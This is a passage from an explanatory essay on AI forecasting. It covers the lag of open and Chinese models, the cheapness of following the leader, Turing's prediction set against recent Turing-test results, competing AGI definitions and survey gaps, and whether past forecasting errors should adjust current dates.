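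Both figures probably understate how far open models lag behind the leading ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a company that is ahead may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. The estimates also rest on different methods, so the fall from a year to three months may not be a real change. In the June 2026 ranking, the fourth-placed model, from xAI, was ahead of every open model.

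The engineer was right that no company would keep a long lead in quality, but it wasn't hobbyists who closed the gap. They were fine-tuning a model that Meta had spent millions of dollars to train, and the open models that have stayed near the frontier since then come from companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which train their own. Small groups can now use and adapt models that are nearly the best in the world, but only because large organisations released them for free.

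A company can earn substantial revenue with only a short lead in quality. OpenAI took in around $3.7 billion in 2024, when anyone could use free models that were a few months to a year behind its own.

### China

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated China. In July 2017 Musk forwarded his colleagues an article about the Chinese government's plan to match American AI research by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. By most readings China missed the 2020 target, since the leading language models that year were American. It is too early to judge the 2030 target. Americans had worried about a similar plan earlier, when Japan announced its Fifth Generation project.

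By 2024 it was more common to think that China would stay well behind, mainly because the United States had restricted sales of the best chips. In May of that year Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 eight months later. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months before R1. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

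Schmidt's estimate was therefore several times too long. But the most capable models in that period were all American, so a forecast that China would be behind was right, and the chip restrictions may have contributed to the lag. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute. Surprisingly, this large difference in spending had little effect on how far behind China was.

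### Why the first to reach a level pays the most

Followers can build similar models with fewer resources partly because the leader has to find out what works. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on things other than the final training runs of released models, such as experiments, generating data with other models, and training models that were never released. Much of that compute went on learning what doesn't work. A follower who learns which ideas worked, from papers, rumours or a new employee, can skip many of the failures. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because it makes investors less nervous.

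A follower can also learn from a stronger model through distillation, which means collecting that model's answers and training its own model on them. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models in this way.

If followers can skip the search, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% mostly doesn't. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that figure is somewhat too low because it excludes the cost of training those models but not the cost of the research behind them. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

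Waiting saves money even for a developer who copies nobody in particular. Cottier and colleagues used a rate at which chips give about 38% more computing per dollar each year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost of reaching a fixed level falls by a factor of about 4.1 a year (3 × 1.38). On those numbers, matching a model whose final run cost $490 million would cost:

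| Years later | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|
| 0 | $490 million |
| 1 | About $120 million |
| 2 | About $29 million |
| 3 | About $7 million |

The rate for algorithms is very uncertain, and a follower benefits only if the methods spread. But the calculation comes fairly close to DeepSeek's reported cost. GPT-4's final run would have cost about $80 million at cloud prices, if it followed the usual factor of two. When DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, matching GPT-4 should have cost about $7 million. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for a somewhat better model. Its engineers were clearly very good, but the price that shocked people in January 2025 was close to what existing trends implied.

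Forecasts of who will build advanced AI first should therefore differ greatly from forecasts of who will have it two years later. Being first has required access to billions of dollars a year, and nothing since 2020 suggests this is about to change. Having it later could take a small fraction of that, which would put it within reach of dozens of companies and many governments.

The calculation assumes, however, that followers are trying to reach a fixed level of ability. If the first developer to automate AI research can use that automation to improve its systems faster than costs fall for everyone else, a seven-month lag could mean a gap in ability that grows every month. How easily improvements spread, which Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about, would then matter more than any developer's budget.

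## What counts as arrival, and whether past errors correct present forecasts

People have to agree on which machine counts as advanced AI before they can say who built it first or how far off a forecast was. Most of the errors measured so far depend on the usual view that human-level AI hasn't arrived, which a sizeable minority of researchers rejected by October 2026. Even people who agree on a definition disagree about how to use the record of past forecasts. Some would make every new forecast later because the founders predicted dates that were too early, while others think the founders' errors have little bearing on today's forecasts.

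### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and has to work out which is which. The man pretends to be a woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A computer then takes the man's place and pretends to be human. People now call this game the Turing test.

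Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine had to fool at least 30% of interrogators, while 50% would be wrong if they simply guessed. He thought this would take about a billion bits of storage, or 125 megabytes. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which wasn't true in 2000 and isn't quite true now.

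*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a related game, points out that Turing's 70% figure was only a prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark. His own test was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man imitates a woman. He seems to have thought passing this test would be much harder than meeting the 70% figure. On BBC radio in 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

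The table shows how often players fooled the interrogator in recent three-player games. The five-minute results come from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) and UC San Diego's account of the same experiments, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The other results come from Temtsin and colleagues. A "persona" is an instruction to play a character, here an introverted young person who uses slang.

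| Player | Time limit | Interrogators fooled |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
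| GPT-4-Turbo, posing as a student | None | 3% (1 of 37) |
| A man posing as a woman | None | 57% (21 of 37) |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 fooled interrogators more than 30% of the time even without a persona, so Turing's prediction had come true by 2025, about 25 years late. It may have come true slightly earlier. *Who are you?* reports that players in an online game recognised chatbots only 60% of the time, but the game lasted two minutes and Turing had specified five.

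Turing was much further off on the size of the machine. This version of LLaMa-3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each need about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. His 30% was also an odd standard, because ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, scored within seven points of it.

Whether a machine has passed Turing's own test is less clear. Temtsin and colleagues are the only researchers in the table who ran the man-and-woman game for comparison, and GPT-4-Turbo did far worse than the men. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their data don't support this suggestion very well, since they found no statistically significant link between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right. The 15-minute games also count against the suggestion.

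The choice of model and instructions is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and the researchers had told it to use formal language, write at most two sentences at a time and seldom ask a question, which is not how most students chat. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by giving a current model a good persona, removing the time limit and keeping the man-and-woman comparison. If the model did as well as the men, Turing's 1950 forecast would have been about 25 years too early and his 1952 forecast at least 25 years too late.

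### The charge of moving the goalposts

AI enthusiasts complain that whenever a machine meets a standard, critics replace it with a harder one. Playing chess at champion level seemed to need general intelligence until a computer did it. Conversation was the next standard, and now that machines can pass as people, critics say this doesn't show much either.

In 1950, Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as falling in love, using words properly, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. People usually gave no reasons for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the limited machines they had seen. His criticism was partly justified, since machines now do at least two of the things on his list.

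Critics reply that the early tests turned out to be poor measures. A person who can hold a good conversation can usually do much else, so it was natural to expect the same of a machine. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4.5 experiment, told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He said the models had won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew. Turing foresaw this tactic, writing that a machine would deliberately get some sums wrong to confuse the interrogator. If a machine does better by hiding its abilities, the result can't be used to measure how extensive they are.

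An old forecast should be scored by its original standard, however poor that standard was. Turing's prediction therefore counts as 25 years too early, whether or not GPT-4.5 can think.

Choosing a better standard for new forecasts is reasonable. The charge of moving the goalposts is fair against anyone who said beforehand that a test would convince them and then changed their mind. Critics can avoid this charge by writing down in advance which result would convince them.

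Newer tests have the same weakness. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorised answers would not help, and a harder version followed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that two leading models scored roughly 70% and 85% on the harder version in February 2026. The researchers could not tell whether the models had become better at abstract reasoning or only at this kind of puzzle.

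### Whether AGI already exists

In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible.

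This was a small online survey, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The percentages imply that 23 people thought AGI existed but only 20 were sure that current methods were enough to reach it, so at least three people thought AGI existed without being sure that current methods could produce it.

More careful forecasts differ in what they count as arrival and in who decides. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use one of the more demanding skill levels as their standard but still find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030.

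| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Who decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Nobody named | Plausible by 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Nobody named | 50% chance by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Nobody named | 50% chance by 2116 |
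| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Most of the panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Tournament, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Bostrom | 1% or 9% chance by 2030 |

"A wide range" is much easier to satisfy than "every". A system that excelled at law, medicine and programming but couldn't manage a building project might meet Shah and colleagues' standard but not the panel's. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involves.

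The 2022 tournament named Bostrom as the judge instead of defining AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the logarithmic penalty will be about 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts, and the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, both groups will have nearly perfect scores, and the result will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The question will therefore separate the groups clearly only if Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, which both considered unlikely, and even that result will depend partly on how he uses the term.

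### Two dates for nearly the same event

The 2023 survey's date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than its date for HLMI, which is hard to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and still 56 years in the survey from the end of 2024.

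Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question about all occupations after answering others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and after being asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.

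Respondents may also have imagined companies actually replacing their staff, though the survey told them to consider only whether replacing them would be feasible. The same mistake appears in the RAND report, which describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The way the survey asked for a date also had a large effect. The combined forecast was 17 years away among respondents who gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and 34 years away among those who gave the probability for particular years.

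Sometimes, though, a big change in the definition barely changes the forecast. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. That is a much lower standard than doing every task, but the answer was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 that researchers gave for every task in 2016. Perhaps many respondents don't read the definition closely and just say when they expect AI to be about as capable as people.

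If machines became able to do every task and every occupation in 2060, the 2047 forecast would be 13 years too early and the 2116 forecast 56 years too late, though both came from the same survey. In a future survey, researchers could test how much question order matters by asking some respondents about surgeons and truck drivers before HLMI. If those respondents gave dates for HLMI decades later than the others did, question order would explain much of the gap.

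### Correcting for past errors

A weather forecaster whose temperatures have been two degrees too high all winter should probably subtract two degrees tomorrow. The argument for correcting AI forecasts in the same way is that earlier forecasters missed obstacles nobody had met yet, and today's forecasters can't see theirs either. Psychologists call this the outside view, which means judging a forecast by how similar ones turned out instead of by the details of the case. If someone objects that this time is different, supporters can reasonably reply that AI's founders could have said the same, because they also had real successes and new funding.

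The founders' record suggests a rule such as doubling the predicted wait. This correction is mild, since a computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon and Newell predicted. The table shows four forecasts with their waits doubled.

| Forecast | Stated date | After doubling | Outcome | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 1977 | 1997 | Falls from 30 years to 20 |
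| Turing, 1950: fools 30% of interrogators | 2000 | 2050 | By 2025 | Stays at about 25 years |
| Researchers, 2016: a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2030 | 2023 | Grows from nothing to 7 years |
| Tournament experts, 2022: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | About 2030 | About 2038 | 2025 | Grows from 5 years to 13 |

The experts' date of about 2030 is the least certain figure here, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. They gave gold by July 2025 a probability of 8.6%, so their median date must have been later than that. Their forecast wait was therefore already too long, and doubling it would make the error bigger.

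The Olympiad also suggests the opposite rule. Gold took three years instead of eight, so someone who learned from that case alone would multiply every wait by three-eighths. The researchers' latest date for HLMI was 2042, which was 18 years away when they gave it. Different corrections change it greatly:

| Multiply the wait by | Lesson taken from | Corrected date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | Olympiad gold | About 2031 |
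| 1 | No correction | 2042 |
| 2 | The founders, roughly | 2060 |
| 4 | Chess | 2096 |

The most direct test of such rules is Levermore's check of the 2016 survey, which found that making the predicted waits either longer or shorter worsened their scores. Those forecasts were apparently best left unadjusted, though they covered only fairly narrow tasks.

Correcting current forecasts for past errors works only if the cause of those errors is still present. People who reject the founders' record as a guide say the cause is gone, because neural networks keep improving as they grow and the field no longer depends on a few government agencies.

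This defence is strongest if larger versions of current methods are enough to reach AGI, because the remaining work would then resemble the kind of progress that forecasters have recently underestimated. If AGI needs a new discovery, forecasters are again guessing when somebody will have an idea, and the founders' errors become relevant. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in the field. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

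Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. To settle the dispute, those models would have to do well on tasks unlike anything in their training, including long problems with many steps. Higher benchmark scores wouldn't be enough, because both sides expect them.

The RAND report also explains why nobody can yet calculate the right correction. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for the arrival of AGI. It is also unclear whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more.

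These points are sound, but the report needs checking against its sources. Language models wrote most of the first draft, while researchers directed, revised and fact-checked it. The report repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts without Grace's correction. It also treats the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute models as a strong signal, on the grounds that the methods are independent. They are only partly independent, because the people behind them follow the same news.

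Past errors are a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it. Someone who found all four multipliers equally plausible would have a range from the early 2030s to the 2090s. Their middle date would be around 2050, less than ten years later than the researchers' own.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. If investors believe that AGI is near, they may pay for more computers and researchers, which could bring it nearer. The same forecast could alarm governments into slowing the work down.

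The RAND report's example is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips and which the American chip industry later used as its planning baseline. Moore said that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it doesn't keep up.

A forecast could turn out wrong by years because people acted on it. Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as the best system has today, and that effective compute is growing fourfold a year. A forecaster correctly calculates that this will take five years at that rate. If the forecast attracts enough money to raise growth to sixfold a year, AGI arrives in a little under four years. If it leads to restrictions that cut growth to twofold, AGI takes ten years. The forecast would be about a year too late in the first case and five years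 too early in the second, although the forecaster made the same calculation from the same facts in both.

Pessimistic forecasts can also contribute to the delays they predict. ALPAC's doubts about machine translation were justified, but American support for the research then declined, and nobody knows how much sooner translation would have improved if funding had continued. Routinely doubling every predicted wait could likewise discourage investors, and any resulting delay would make the longer forecast look justified.

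Turing thought conjectures could do no harm as long as people kept them separate from proven facts, and he valued them because "they suggest useful lines of research". He probably underestimated the harm, given what happened to laboratories whose sponsors had believed early forecasts.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating their conditions, for example by giving one date if spending on training keeps growing at its present rate and another if that growth stops. Evaluators would then score only the forecast whose condition held. Some of the other 2030 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament will also help, including those on American spending on computer research and development and on the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. If AGI comes earlier than the forecasters expected and spending is also far above their forecasts, they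 may have misjudged spending more than the difficulty of building AGI.
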